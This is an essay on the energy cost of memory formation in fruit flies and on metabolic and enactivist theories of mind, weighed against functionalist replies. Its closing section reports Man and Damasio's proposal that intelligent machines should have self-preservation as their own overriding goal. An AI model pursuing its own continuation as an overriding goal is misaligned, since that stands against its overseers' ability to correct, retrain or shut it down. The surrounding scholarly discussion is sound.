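# The energy cost of learning: memory formation under a limited energy budget, and what it means for metabolic theories of mind

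## Memory, synapses and the energy an animal lives on

Animals learn by altering their nervous systems, which uses energy. Biologists have studied this energy use mostly in the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, and found that forming one long-lived kind of memory uses enough energy to shorten a starving fly's life. The work also bears on the philosophy of mind, since some theorists hold that a mind depends on a living system's use of energy to maintain itself.

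### How a synapse changes

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. When an electrical pulse (a spike) reaches the end of the sending neuron, it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter binds to receptor proteins on the receiving neuron, which causes ions to flow across the membrane and shifts the neuron's voltage. The size of that shift is the strength of the synapse. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting increase or decrease in this strength and is the main proposed basis of memory.

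Most of what neuroscientists know about how synapses strengthen comes from long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in strength that Bliss and Lømo described in 1973 in the rabbit hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term potentiation*, review fifty years of work on its mechanisms. The best-studied synapses use the transmitter glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors carry the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors add almost nothing to it, because they open only when glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already active. In effect, they detect that the two cells fired together. Calcium then enters the receiving cell and switches on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins already present. Within minutes the synapse holds more AMPA receptors, so the next spike produces a larger response.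 The extra receptors need not be new. Nowacka, Getz and colleagues (2024), in *Activity-dependent diffusion trapping of AMPA receptors as a key step*, favour the hypothesis that receptors constantly drift in the membrane and that activity traps more of them at the synapse.

This early phase uses materials already in the cell, and it fades. A late phase, which can last for days or longer, usually requires the cell to make new proteins. *Properties and mechanisms of olfactory learning and memory* puts the boundary at roughly four hours. When experimenters blocked protein synthesis in rats while inducing LTP, the synapses strengthened normally but weakened again within three to four hours. In *Rapid and Long-Lasting Increase in Sites for Synapse Assembly during Late-Phase Potentiation*, Antonova, Lu and colleagues (2009) observed both phases in cultured rat neurons. Clusters of synaptic protein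 multiplied within 10 to 30 minutes. This required the assembly of actin, the protein of the cell's internal scaffolding, but not protein synthesis. Three hours later, the extra clusters were still there only if the cell could make new protein. Most of them continually came apart and re-formed at sites more stable than the clusters themselves, which suggests that the cell keeps rebuilding a strengthened synapse.

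The rebuilding involves much of the cell. Signals travel from the synapse to the nucleus and switch on genes. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, then make proteins from the resulting messenger RNA, both in the cell body and in the branches near the synapses, and the proteins have to reach the synapses that need them. All of this uses ATP, the cell's immediate source of energy. Kinases take phosphate groups from ATP, motor proteins use it to carry cargo along the branches, and actin uses it as it assembles. Nobody knows which process uses the most. Van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, cite an argument that protein synthesis, the obvious candidate, takes relatively little energy, since neurons replace their proteins all the time whether or not the animal is learning.

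The link between lasting change and new protein holds in most experiments, but it also has exceptions. In *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis*, Villers, Godaux and Ris (2012) induced LTP that lasted more than eight hours in hippocampal slices treated with either of two drugs that block protein synthesis.

### Teaching a fly to avoid a smell

Flies, which have no hippocampus, also form some memories that require new protein and others that do not. The standard training pairs a smell with an electric shock, a form of Pavlovian conditioning. Okray and Waddell (2025), in *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila*, trace its current form to Tim Tully's work in Chip Quinn's laboratory in the 1980s. In a typical version, described in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body is the trigger* (Plaçais, de Tredern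 and colleagues, 2017), experimenters put 40 to 50 flies in a tube with a steady flow of air. Each training cycle starts with one minute of an odour, during which the flies receive 12 shocks of 60 volts. Forty-five seconds after that minute ends, the flies smell a second odour for a minute, without shocks.

To test the memory, the experimenters move the flies to a T-shaped maze with one odour in each arm and count how many go each way. *TORC2*, a study of memory loss in ageing, gives the usual formula for the score, the performance index, here multiplied by 100:

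$$PI = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{unshocked}} - N_{\text{shocked}}}{N_{\text{unshocked}} + N_{\text{shocked}}}$$

An even split scores 0, and a group in which every fly avoids the shocked odour scores 100. Flies may already prefer one odour, so the experimenters train a second group with the odours swapped and average the two scores. Scores a day after training are often modest. A score of 20 means that 60 of every 100 flies avoided the shocked odour.

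One cycle leaves a memory that this test barely detects after 24 hours. Repeating the cycle five to ten times makes the memory last longer, but how much longer depends heavily on the timing. In massed training the cycles follow one another without a break, while in spaced training the flies rest for 15 minutes between cycles. Fed flies form long-term memory (LTM) after spaced training, which lasts for days and requires new proteins. Massed training leaves anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM), which fades within a day or two and does not. Both groups get the same odours and the same number of shocks, so comparing them helps show what the more durable memory requires.

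Both kinds of training give a positive score at 24 hours, so experimenters use two further tests to distinguish LTM from ARM. The first uses cycloheximide, a drug that blocks protein synthesis and prevents LTM but not ARM. Plaçais and colleagues fed it to flies, mixed with sugar, for 14 hours or more before training. The second test uses mutants. Flies with a defective *radish* gene lose ARM but can still form LTM. Defects in *crammer* or *debra*, or interference with CREB, a protein that switches on other genes, impair LTM.

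ARM originally meant the part of a memory that survives when flies are chilled to about 4 °C, which stops them moving, two hours after a single training cycle. Flies chilled straight after training lose the memory altogether. It is unclear whether the cold anaesthetises the flies or merely immobilises them (Bourouliti and Skoulakis, 2022, *Anesthesia Resistant Memories in Drosophila, a Working Perspective*). Researchers later extended the name to the memory left by massed training, because both kinds resist cycloheximide and depend on *radish*. The extension was somewhat hasty. When Bourouliti and Skoulakis (2022), in *Cold Shock Disrupts Massed Training-Elicited Memory in Drosophila*, chilled flies two hours after five massed cycles, the next day's score fell from about 20 to about 8 in one common laboratory strain. Much of what is called ARM is therefore not resistant to chilling. It still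 does not require new protein, however, and laboratories that study energy and memory have mostly kept the broad usage.

In the usual test of LTM, a fly that picks the unshocked odour might be avoiding the shocked odour or approaching the safe one. Okray and Waddell describe experiments that instead offered each trained odour against an unfamiliar one. After spaced training, flies both avoided the shocked odour and approached the unshocked one. The most persistent part of the memory appeared to be that the unshocked odour was safe, while the aversion to the shocked odour behaved like ARM. If that is right, the rests between training sessions give the fly a memory of safety as much as a longer-lasting fear.

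All of this concerns aversive memory, which links a cue to harm. In appetitive training, flies are made hungry and then smell an odour for two minutes in the presence of sugar, and they later approach that odour. A single session, with no repetition or rests, is enough to produce LTM that needs new protein and lasts for days.

### The mushroom body and its fuel

Flies form these memories in the mushroom body, a paired structure in the insect brain. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that destroying it chemically abolishes learned aversion to odours but leaves inborn aversion intact. Aso, Hattori and colleagues (2014) mapped its cells in *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic*. On each side of the brain, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells receive signals about smell, each from a haphazard set of sources (6.4 on average), so each odour activates its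 own small set of cells. Their long parallel fibres run through the lobes of the mushroom body, where they form synapses with a much smaller number of output neurons, of 21 types, which steer the fly towards or away from a smell.

Dopamine neurons provide the teaching signal. The output neurons divide the lobes into 15 compartments, and each of the 20 types of dopamine neuron sends fibres to one or two of them. A shock activates some of these dopamine neurons, which release dopamine in their own compartments, where it alters the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. The Kenyon cells active at that moment are the ones that respond to the odour in the tube, so the fly learns to associate that odour with the shock. Some dopamine neurons also help determine which memories last. Plaçais and colleagues identify one type, MP1, as a control point for long-term memory.

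Kenyon cells release acetylcholine rather than glutamate, so memory in the fly differs from hippocampal LTP, but both need fuel, and both need new protein to last. Cells get ATP mainly by breaking down glucose. The first stage, glycolysis, yields a small amount of ATP and a molecule called pyruvate, which mitochondria then burn to yield far more. Glia carry out much of the first stage for neurons. In the fly, cortex glia wrap around the cell bodies of neurons, astrocyte-like glia touch the synapses, and ensheathing glia mark off the larger regions of the brain. *Glycolysis-derived alanine from glia fuels neuronal mitochondria for memory in Drosophila* (Rabah, Francés and colleagues, 2023) describes one way that glia fuel neurons. Cortex glia turn glucose into pyruvate and the pyruvate into the amino acid alanine, which passes to the Kenyon cells. These convert it back into pyruvate for their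 mitochondria. Reducing the enzyme that makes alanine from pyruvate, in the cortex glia alone, impaired LTM but spared the memory left by massed training. Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila* that memory from massed training depends on fats, which the same glia export and the Kenyon cells burn.

Energy reserve and energy flux are easy to confuse. An animal's energy reserve is the stored energy it can use before it must eat or die, while energy flux is the rate at which a cell consumes fuel. Flux in the mushroom body may be low in a fat fly and could in principle be high in a starving one until its reserve runs out.

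### Four costs

The "energy cost of learning" can mean at least four things. The first is signalling, the energy used to run synapses as they are. Every spike and every synaptic response lets ions across the membrane, and the cell uses ATP to pump them back. A fly that smells an odour uses this energy whether or not it learns anything. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* repeats the usual estimates that the brain makes up 2% of body mass but takes 20% of the body's resting energy, and that neurons use 75–80% of the brain's share. By the same estimates, synaptic transmission accounts for 44% of the energy neurons use, spikes for 16% and maintaining the resting voltage for 15%.

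Changing a synapse takes extra energy over the minutes and hours in which the cell moves receptors, builds scaffolding and makes protein. Maintaining the change also takes energy for as long as the memory lasts, because the parts of a synapse wear out. Learning can also increase the energy used for signalling afterwards, because a stronger synapse admits more ions each time it is used.

Building and maintaining a brain that can learn also takes energy. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, call this a constitutive cost, which an animal bears even if it never learns anything. They contrast it with the induced costs of learning, storing and recalling, which are spread across the other three kinds of cost.

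An experiment's control group determines which of these costs it can detect. Plaçais and colleagues compare trained flies with flies given "unpaired" training, in which the same shocks come three minutes before the first of the same odours, so the flies learn no link between them. Both groups have sensed the same things and have the same kind of brain, so most of the signalling cost and all of the constitutive cost should cancel out. Any remaining difference comes from changing synapses, from the first hours of maintaining them, or from any extra signalling while the memory settles. Measuring constitutive costs requires a different comparison, such as between animals bred to learn fast and ordinary animals, with neither group trained.

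A fly bears all four costs itself. Its energy budget is a store that it must refill itself, and it dies if the store runs out. Energy it spends on a memory is no longer available to keep it alive. A computer also uses energy when it learns, but normally someone else pays for the electricity. It is unclear whether this difference matters to having a mind. A creature that learns using its own energy may have something that a system running on another's supply must lack, or using its own energy may be just one of the circumstances of having a body.

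## The view that a mind depends on managing its own energy

Metabolic theories of mind link the mind to metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism takes in food, uses it to run and rebuild its body, and gets rid of the waste. Their defenders mean different things by "mind". Some want to explain cognition (sensing, remembering and deciding) or agency (acting for goals of one's own). Others want to explain consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the creature. They also disagree about whether metabolism is enough to produce these things, is merely required for them, or is only evidence about them.

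### Need and concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the view its classic form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He started from the fact that an organism, unlike a stone, persists by replacing its matter and dies if it stops. Jonas thought this made organisms unlike engines, because food becomes part of the animal but fuel does not become part of the engine. He had the core of the idea by 1944, when he was a soldier. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he wrote to his wife that the essence of life is not identical with the matter that composes it, and that an organism approaches the outside world through an overwhelming interest in its own life-process.

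Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free because it does not depend on any particular piece of matter, and needful because it must always find more. It has to keep working to exist, so Jonas concluded that it has a concern for itself that no stone has. Food and poison matter to it because they affect whether it survives.

In animals this concern becomes richer, because an animal usually has to travel to its food. In a discussion of the book, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains that perception and action deal with the distance between the animal and what it needs, while emotion deals with the delay. Need turns into desire and fear. All of this requires a metabolism that can store energy for later movement. An energy reserve is therefore part of Jonas's explanation of wanting, since a creature without one could not survive until it reached its food.

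Jonas thought metabolism was enough for a basic self-concern but not for a mind. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, a summary of his later essays, reports his view that organisms form an ascending order and that not all of them have mind or will. Some animals also have desire, emotion and thought, which in his view require metabolism.

In a short appendix to the book, Jonas excluded DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolism, as exceptional cases in which the matter stays the same. Dheur and Saupe (2018) analyse this appendix in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*. If Jonas were right, the view would be hard to extend to learning, because the cells that store memories would not take part in the process that gives an animal its concerns. But neurons replace their proteins all the time, and a lasting memory usually requires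 new ones, so Jonas's theory is better without the appendix.

The philosopher Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) combined Jonas's account with Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's biological theory that living things are distinguished by autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually remakes its own components and maintains the boundary around them. A cell does this, whereas a car factory makes cars rather than itself. Thompson argued that a self-producing thing has purposes of its own, which no designer gave it, and that its surroundings have meaning for it. In *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), he calls living beings "sense-making beings" for this reason. One of his examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a molecule that counts as food because the bacterium can metabolize it.

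This approach to the mind is called enactivism, and Hverven (2021) identifies Jonas's reading of metabolism as a central inspiration for it. According to Wheeler, Thompson thought that other theorists who linked life and mind had looked only at organisation and behaviour and neglected experience. Thompson claimed that some concepts people need to understand human experience, such as needful freedom, also apply to life itself.

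Thompson was more cautious about consciousness. Siewert points out in a review of *Mind in Life* that Thompson did not claim to close the gap between consciousness and the rest of nature completely. Protevi's notes on the book describe the selfhood of living things as a precursor of consciousness. In *Could all life be sentient*, Thompson (2022) considered biopsychism, the position that all organisms have feeling but not all matter does. He set aside the stronger claim that only organisms have feeling, because assessing it would mean assessing whether some robots could have feeling too. Thompson treats life as sufficient for sense-making, which he counts as a basic form of cognition, but he leaves open whether life is necessary for feeling.

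Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, pointed out that autopoiesis alone does not explain why starving is worse for a cell than being well fed. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, and a half-starved cell and a well-fed one both produce themselves. He therefore added a further condition, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. Near the limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that carry it towards that limit from changes that carry it away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones.

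Suppose an animal has an energy reserve $E$ and dies when $E$ reaches zero. It stays alive as long as $E > 0$, but to be adaptive it must also respond to the direction in which $E$ is changing. When $E$ is low and $dE/dt$ is negative, it has to do something that raises $dE/dt$, such as looking for food or using less energy. A falling reserve is then bad for the animal in a sense that is visible in its behavior well before it dies.

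Di Paolo holds that self-production is not enough for sense-making or agency. Di Paolo and Thompson describe the later concepts of enactivism as extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it. Their central concept is now autonomy, which applies to networks of processes that sustain one another and would otherwise run down. Such a network need not be chemical, so a machine that had to keep itself going might in principle qualify.

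### The fine detail of a living brain

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, bases his argument less on concern than on what happens inside cells. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) starts with the molecular scale at which metabolism takes place. The molecules are in water and constantly moving, and water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by biasing this motion in useful directions. Even the simplest known metabolisms involve many hundreds of chemicals.

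All known organisms with a metabolism also do something that at least resembles cognition. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the current level of a chemical with the level a few seconds ago. It swims straight when conditions are improving and tumbles at random when they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls this proto-cognition, because the bacterium senses and responds in ways that keep it alive. He thinks the bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera does. A camera also senses and computes, but it does not control its own boundaries or maintain a metabolism. He leaves open whether a metabolism could exist without proto-cognition.

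Metabolism thus makes an organism a subject in a minimal sense. Godfrey-Smith does not think this is enough for subjective experience, which he thinks also requires a richer kind of sensing and action. He is fairly confident in treating experience as a matter of degree among animals from the Cambrian period onwards, about 540 million years ago, when bodies with legs, claws and sophisticated eyes appeared. He does not entirely dismiss biopsychism, the view that all living things have some experience. He also argues that there is no reason to think a system built from ordinary computer parts could have experience relevantly like a human's, though this leaves open whether it could have experience of some other kind.

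Godfrey-Smith reaches this conclusion from within functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. His objection is that a computer does not do everything a brain does, whereas other people who doubt that machines have minds often seem to object only to the material. He accepts that a robot and an animal may both really perceive, learn and remember when their activities are described coarsely. But those activities differ enormously in their finer details, and some of the differences matter to cognition.

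Plasticity is one of his examples. A neuron exposed repeatedly to the same stimulus fires differently each time, because its own activity changes it, and the brain can use these changes to learn. Engineers design computers to change as little as possible with use, except where changes are programmed. A neuron's information processing is also hard to separate from its upkeep. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects plasticity at synapses, moves between neurons, but blood vessels and glia also take it up and release it.

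Godfrey-Smith applies the same reasoning to a well-known thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices, while the person behaves exactly as before. He argues that the behaviour could not stay exactly the same, because the inside of the head would work more and more differently. He is probably right that the fine detail would change, but it is less clear which details experience depends on. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to make sense of the link between metabolism and experience at all.

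In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard used energy to argue against substrate independence, the claim that thinking and computation do not depend on any particular kind of material. He reasoned that processing information in the real world depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it. Information processing therefore depends on the material, so substrate independence is false. He admitted that this is not a strict deduction, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He concluded only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

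Much of Thagard's evidence concerns efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. He cited a 2020 estimate that an artificial network of the same size would take half a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power plant, on the computers of the time. Chips modelled on the brain are much more efficient. One he described has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts.

Thagard held that every information processor needs energy, including computers, so the need for energy cannot by itself distinguish minds from machines. He used metabolism as evidence that human thought may not transfer to a computer, especially where emotion and consciousness are involved. He did not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible or that a mind requires a metabolism.

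Thagard pointed out that a small change in energy use can have a drastic result once it crosses a threshold. An organism that gets too little food starves, and users discard a computer that uses too much electricity. He treated these as two examples of one phenomenon, but the metabolic camp can make more use of the comparison than he did. For someone who follows Jonas, the difference between the two cases is crucial, because only the organism has to solve its own shortage.

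### Consciousness and staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the boldest claim about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He does not extend this claim to intelligence in general. Intelligence is largely a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of it may be actual intelligence. But he thinks that simulating consciousness may not produce it, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet.

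Seth's positive case begins with predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct itself. According to Seth, what a person consciously perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. Some of the signals come from inside the body and carry information about its physiological condition. The brain uses its predictions about these mainly to control that condition, by predicting a state in which the body can survive and then acting to bring it about. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, and he suggests that brains may have evolved to make predictions because doing so helped keep bodies alive.

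Seth then applies the same reasoning to single neurons, which also have to keep themselves alive. He cites research suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a spike can both carry a signal and protect the cell, and it is hard to say which part of a neuron's activity is the "program" that a computer would have to copy. Seth adopts the phrase "skin in the game" to describe how living systems constantly maintain themselves at several levels at once.

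To connect brains with cells, he uses the free energy principle, a theory on which systems that persist do so by keeping down a quantity called variational free energy, $F$. For sensory signals $s$, to which the system's model of the world assigns a probability $p(s)$,

$$F \geq -\ln p(s)$$

The right-hand side measures how surprising the signals are, so a system that keeps $F$ low avoids surprising signals. For an organism, the unsurprising signals are mostly those it receives while healthy. Seth suggests that lowering $F$ in perception and using up free energy in metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same thing.

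The link between variational free energy and metabolic energy is the weakest part of Seth's case. Variational free energy is a number without units that theorists calculate from probabilities, while the free energy in food is measured in joules. Physics connects the two, since erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, but this does not make them the same quantity. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means. His points about bodily regulation and self-maintaining neurons do not depend on it.

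Seth makes the easier claim that people can understand human consciousness only by taking into account that humans are living organisms. He separates this from the harder claim that consciousness itself depends on life. His evidence supports the easier claim much better, since it comes from living creatures and so cannot show whether something without life could be conscious. He says his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether. The title of O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to Seth's ideas, goes further than Seth does. The essay O'Connor quotes says only that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

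Seth also allows that living things not based on carbon might be conscious. He accepts that a robot that had to maintain its energy supply and structure would regulate itself in a real though non-biological way, but unlike a cell, it would not produce itself. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

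### An argument from learning

None of these writers bases a case on what it costs to learn. Their views do suggest an argument, however, which runs as follows:

1. Only a system that acts to keep itself going can have a mind.
2. In animals, learning draws on the energy reserve that it helps to protect, and the state of the reserve regulates learning.
3. A system whose learning lacks this tie to its own reserve lacks something that a mind needs.
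4. The learning of present machines lacks this tie.
5. Therefore, present machines lack something that a mind needs.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to support premise 3 but do not entail it. Animals might have the tie simply because food is scarce and forming memories takes a lot of energy, just as they have fur because it is cold.

Seth holds premise 1 for consciousness, at least tentatively. Jonas holds something close to it for desire and thought, as do Di Paolo and Thompson for agency, provided that "keeping itself going" can include more than chemistry. Godfrey-Smith commits himself to less. He observes that everything uncontested as having a mind is also alive. This is evidence for the premise, but we would also expect it if evolution had been the only source of minds so far. Thagard does not hold premise 1.

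Premise 2 is a biological claim that comes from the experiments on memory rather than from the philosophers. It depends partly on energy-gated memory, which is memory formation that an animal's energy state, or signals of that state, can permit or block. Jonas's book, Di Paolo's paper and *Mind in Life* all appeared before 2013, when researchers reported that starving flies stop forming an energy-intensive kind of memory. Godfrey-Smith and Thagard wrote later but do not discuss energy-gated memory, although Godfrey-Smith discusses plasticity and Thagard mentions that brains learn efficiently by making local changes to synapses. Seth does not use energy-gated memory in his case for biological naturalism either. He names synaptic plasticity once, in a list of brain processes he considers inseparable from metabolism.

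Premise 4 is a narrower version of a point that Godfrey-Smith and Seth both make. Godfrey-Smith describes the usual artificial system as having "no metabolism but a lot of information-processing", and Seth stresses that computers do not produce themselves. Neither applies the point to the energy a machine uses when it learns.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a reconstruction. Its best support comes from Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity. If a fly stops forming energy-intensive memories because its energy reserve is running down, and lives longer as a result, then it has detected a dangerous change in its own condition and acted against it, which closely fits his definition. The fly's learning would be part of how it keeps itself alive, and its reserve would help to determine what it learns. But regulating memory is only one way to be adaptive. An animal that learned at the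 same rate whether fed or starving, but searched harder for food as it grew hungry, would also satisfy Di Paolo's definition.

Some support for this view comes from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher usually counted as a functionalist rather than a metabolic theorist. *Questioning computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts his suggestion that neurons have to work for their food and that this may be essential for intelligence. But his suggestion is about competition between cells, and a brain could have that without its learning depending on the whole animal's energy reserve.

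The argument's plausibility also depends on what "mind" means. It works best for agency, because a creature that uses its own energy reserve to learn has something at stake in what it learns, which is close to what Jonas and the enactivists mean by having goals of one's own. The argument is much weaker for cognition, since Godfrey-Smith accepts that a machine without a metabolism can genuinely learn and remember. For consciousness, it relies almost entirely on Seth's general case for linking consciousness to life, because that case does not depend on how an animal supplies the energy for its memories.

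## The views that energy only limits a mind, or that its role can be copied

According to the argument from learning, present machines lack something a mind needs, because their learning is not tied to an energy reserve of their own. Functionalists can reply that a mind does not need such a tie. Other researchers accept that self-maintenance matters to minds but think engineers could build machines that maintain themselves.

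### A limit on building a brain

Functionalists can accept most of the biology. Food was often scarce while brains evolved, so natural selection favoured brains that used little energy, and perhaps also flies that, when starved, stopped forming memories that took a lot of energy to form. But functionalists can argue that a constraint on building something is not part of what the thing is. *Against functionalism*, an essay written as a dialogue, gives the example of a steel wing and a bird's wing, which both produce lift despite having very different energy requirements.

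The same example helps functionalists answer Thagard. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, a Polish article on whether consciousness is independent of its substrate, opens with a passage in which Thagard makes the same point about simulated ocean waves as Seth does about rainstorms. Thagard found it equally plausible that simulations of thinking would have consciousness or lack it. A functionalist can agree about the waves by distinguishing, as the dialogue does, an abstract function, such as a table of a logic gate's outputs, from a physical device that performs it. A steel wing can fly even though a simulated wing lifts nothing. On this version of functionalism, a machine must physically do whatever the brain does that matters, but it may use any source of energy.

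Thagard's efficiency figures are therefore irrelevant. A silicon brain that used far more power than a human one would be very expensive to run, but it could still have a mind. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, similarly argues that better energy efficiency makes an AI system more like a brain without making it more likely to be conscious.

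### Replacing a neuron and its power supply

The best-known argument for this position comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has the same experiences. To specify an organization, one lists the components, the states each can take, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs:

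$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t),\dots,s_n(t),\,x(t)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of component $i$ and $x$ is the input. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the whole system is disposed to behave, but it does not include what the components are made of.

Chalmers defends the principle by first assuming it is false, and that a silicon system with exactly the organization of a human brain feels nothing. Surgeons could in principle turn the brain into the silicon system one neuron at a time, using chips that each do exactly what the old neuron did. During the replacement, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, which would be unlike any known law of nature. If it faded, a person halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, could sit at a basketball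 game and sincerely describe bright red uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers considers both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the assumption.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a worse case, in which a patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could correspond to this new, horrified thought, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

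Chalmers argues only that this is plausible and does not claim to prove it. Seth objects that people often fail to notice large changes in what they see. The blog essay answers that those people were not attending to what changed, whereas Joe is looking straight at the uniforms. Seth also objects, following the philosopher Ned Block, that the argument assumes its conclusion. The essay rejects this objection and reports that Block has since changed his mind.

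Suppose that a low energy reserve normally stops an animal from forming lasting memories, and that surgeons replace only the machinery that changes its synapses with a device powered by a battery outside its body. If the device makes lasting changes even when the reserve is low, the starving animal will remember things it would otherwise have lost. Its behaviour will then change, so the replacement argument will not apply. To preserve the organization, engineers would have to add a sensor that detects the animal's energy state and blocks the changes as before. They would also have to make the device burn as much of the animal's sugar as the old machinery did, or the animal would starve more slowly. The only remaining difference would then be the source of the energy used to change the synapses, which by Chalmers's reasoning cannot affect experience.

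The thought experiment therefore supports the functionalist claim that the source of the energy does not matter. It gives much less support to another functionalist claim, that a mind can do without a link between energy and memory, because the engineers had to keep that link in place.

For momentary experience, functionalists can also make a simpler argument. The block is inactive in a well-fed animal, so synapses with and without it change in the same way. It is hard to believe that the colours a spectator sees at a basketball game would dim because of what the spectator's synapses would do in a famine. The argument is weaker for agency. On Di Paolo's account, a creature is an agent partly because of how it responds when its survival is at risk, which is when the block matters.

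Thagard objected to gradual replacement on practical grounds. Chips take up more room than the neurons they would replace, run on different timing, and use electricity instead of chemical energy. He compared them to artificial hearts, which surgeons still used only as temporary replacements decades after the first implant in 1982. Chalmers had already answered this kind of objection in 1995. He argued that a shortage of room in the skull is a technical fact with no clear bearing on the principle. If silicon could not do a neuron's job, no silicon system would have the brain's organization, and the principle would not apply to silicon.

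This answer saves the principle but makes it less useful to anyone who wants to know about machines. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, organizational invariance is compatible with a world in which only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the organization that consciousness requires. Thagard and Godfrey-Smith could therefore be right about computers even if Chalmers is right about organization.

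Functionalists should expect energy-gated memory to matter to a mind only through its effects on what the animal remembers and does. On their view, a fly without the energy gate would have different memories after a famine but no less of a mind. But Chalmers's own standard counts how a system would behave in a famine as part of its organization. The gate is part of the fly's organization by that standard, so functionalists need a further argument before they can treat it as just a by-product of scarcity.

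### The replies to Seth

Several commentators on Seth consider why any biological feature should be necessary for consciousness. According to the blog essay on Seth, the philosopher Leonard Dung summarizes the reasoning as follows: only living systems can have a certain feature, consciousness requires that feature, and so only living systems can be conscious. Dung finds no good reason in Seth's article to accept that consciousness requires any of the features it proposes.

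Matthias Michel, quoted in the same essay, replies that living bodies also digest food, fight infections and keep breathing under general anaesthesia. None of this is conscious, although it all helps to keep the body alive. The same objection applies to energy-gated memory. It helps an animal survive, but that doesn't show that it is necessary for consciousness. Anyone who thinks it is necessary needs evidence that it distinguishes conscious creatures or states from unconscious ones.

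Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. The first is that computers cannot match even the broad abilities of a simple conscious animal, perhaps a frog. He concedes that they do not yet match its real-time bodily behaviour, but he sees no argument in principle that they will fall short. The second is that a computer could match all of the frog's broad abilities and still feel nothing, because it lacked some fine-grained process. Consciousness would then make no difference to any of the abilities psychologists normally connect with it. Schwitzgebel does not rule this out, but he thinks its defenders have to argue for it.

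Energy-gated memory does little to support either version. A few lines of code can make a computer's learning depend on a stored number, so computers can have such a gate too. A biological naturalist could insist that the gate counts only if it involves ATP, but Schwitzgebel argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those with a chemistry like ours were conscious. The biological naturalist would then have to explain why another energy-carrying molecule could replace ATP but a battery could not.

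### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers agree with Jonas and Seth that it matters whether a system has to keep itself going. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They conclude that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal states within limits compatible with life. Man and Damasio argue that in creatures with minds, feelings are the mental expression of how well this regulation is going.

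They propose building such machines with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid metal. Engineers in that field have made skins that can locate damage and circuits that can heal. Man and Damasio predict that the machines would have something equivalent to feeling, work better across a range of environments, and help scientists study consciousness.

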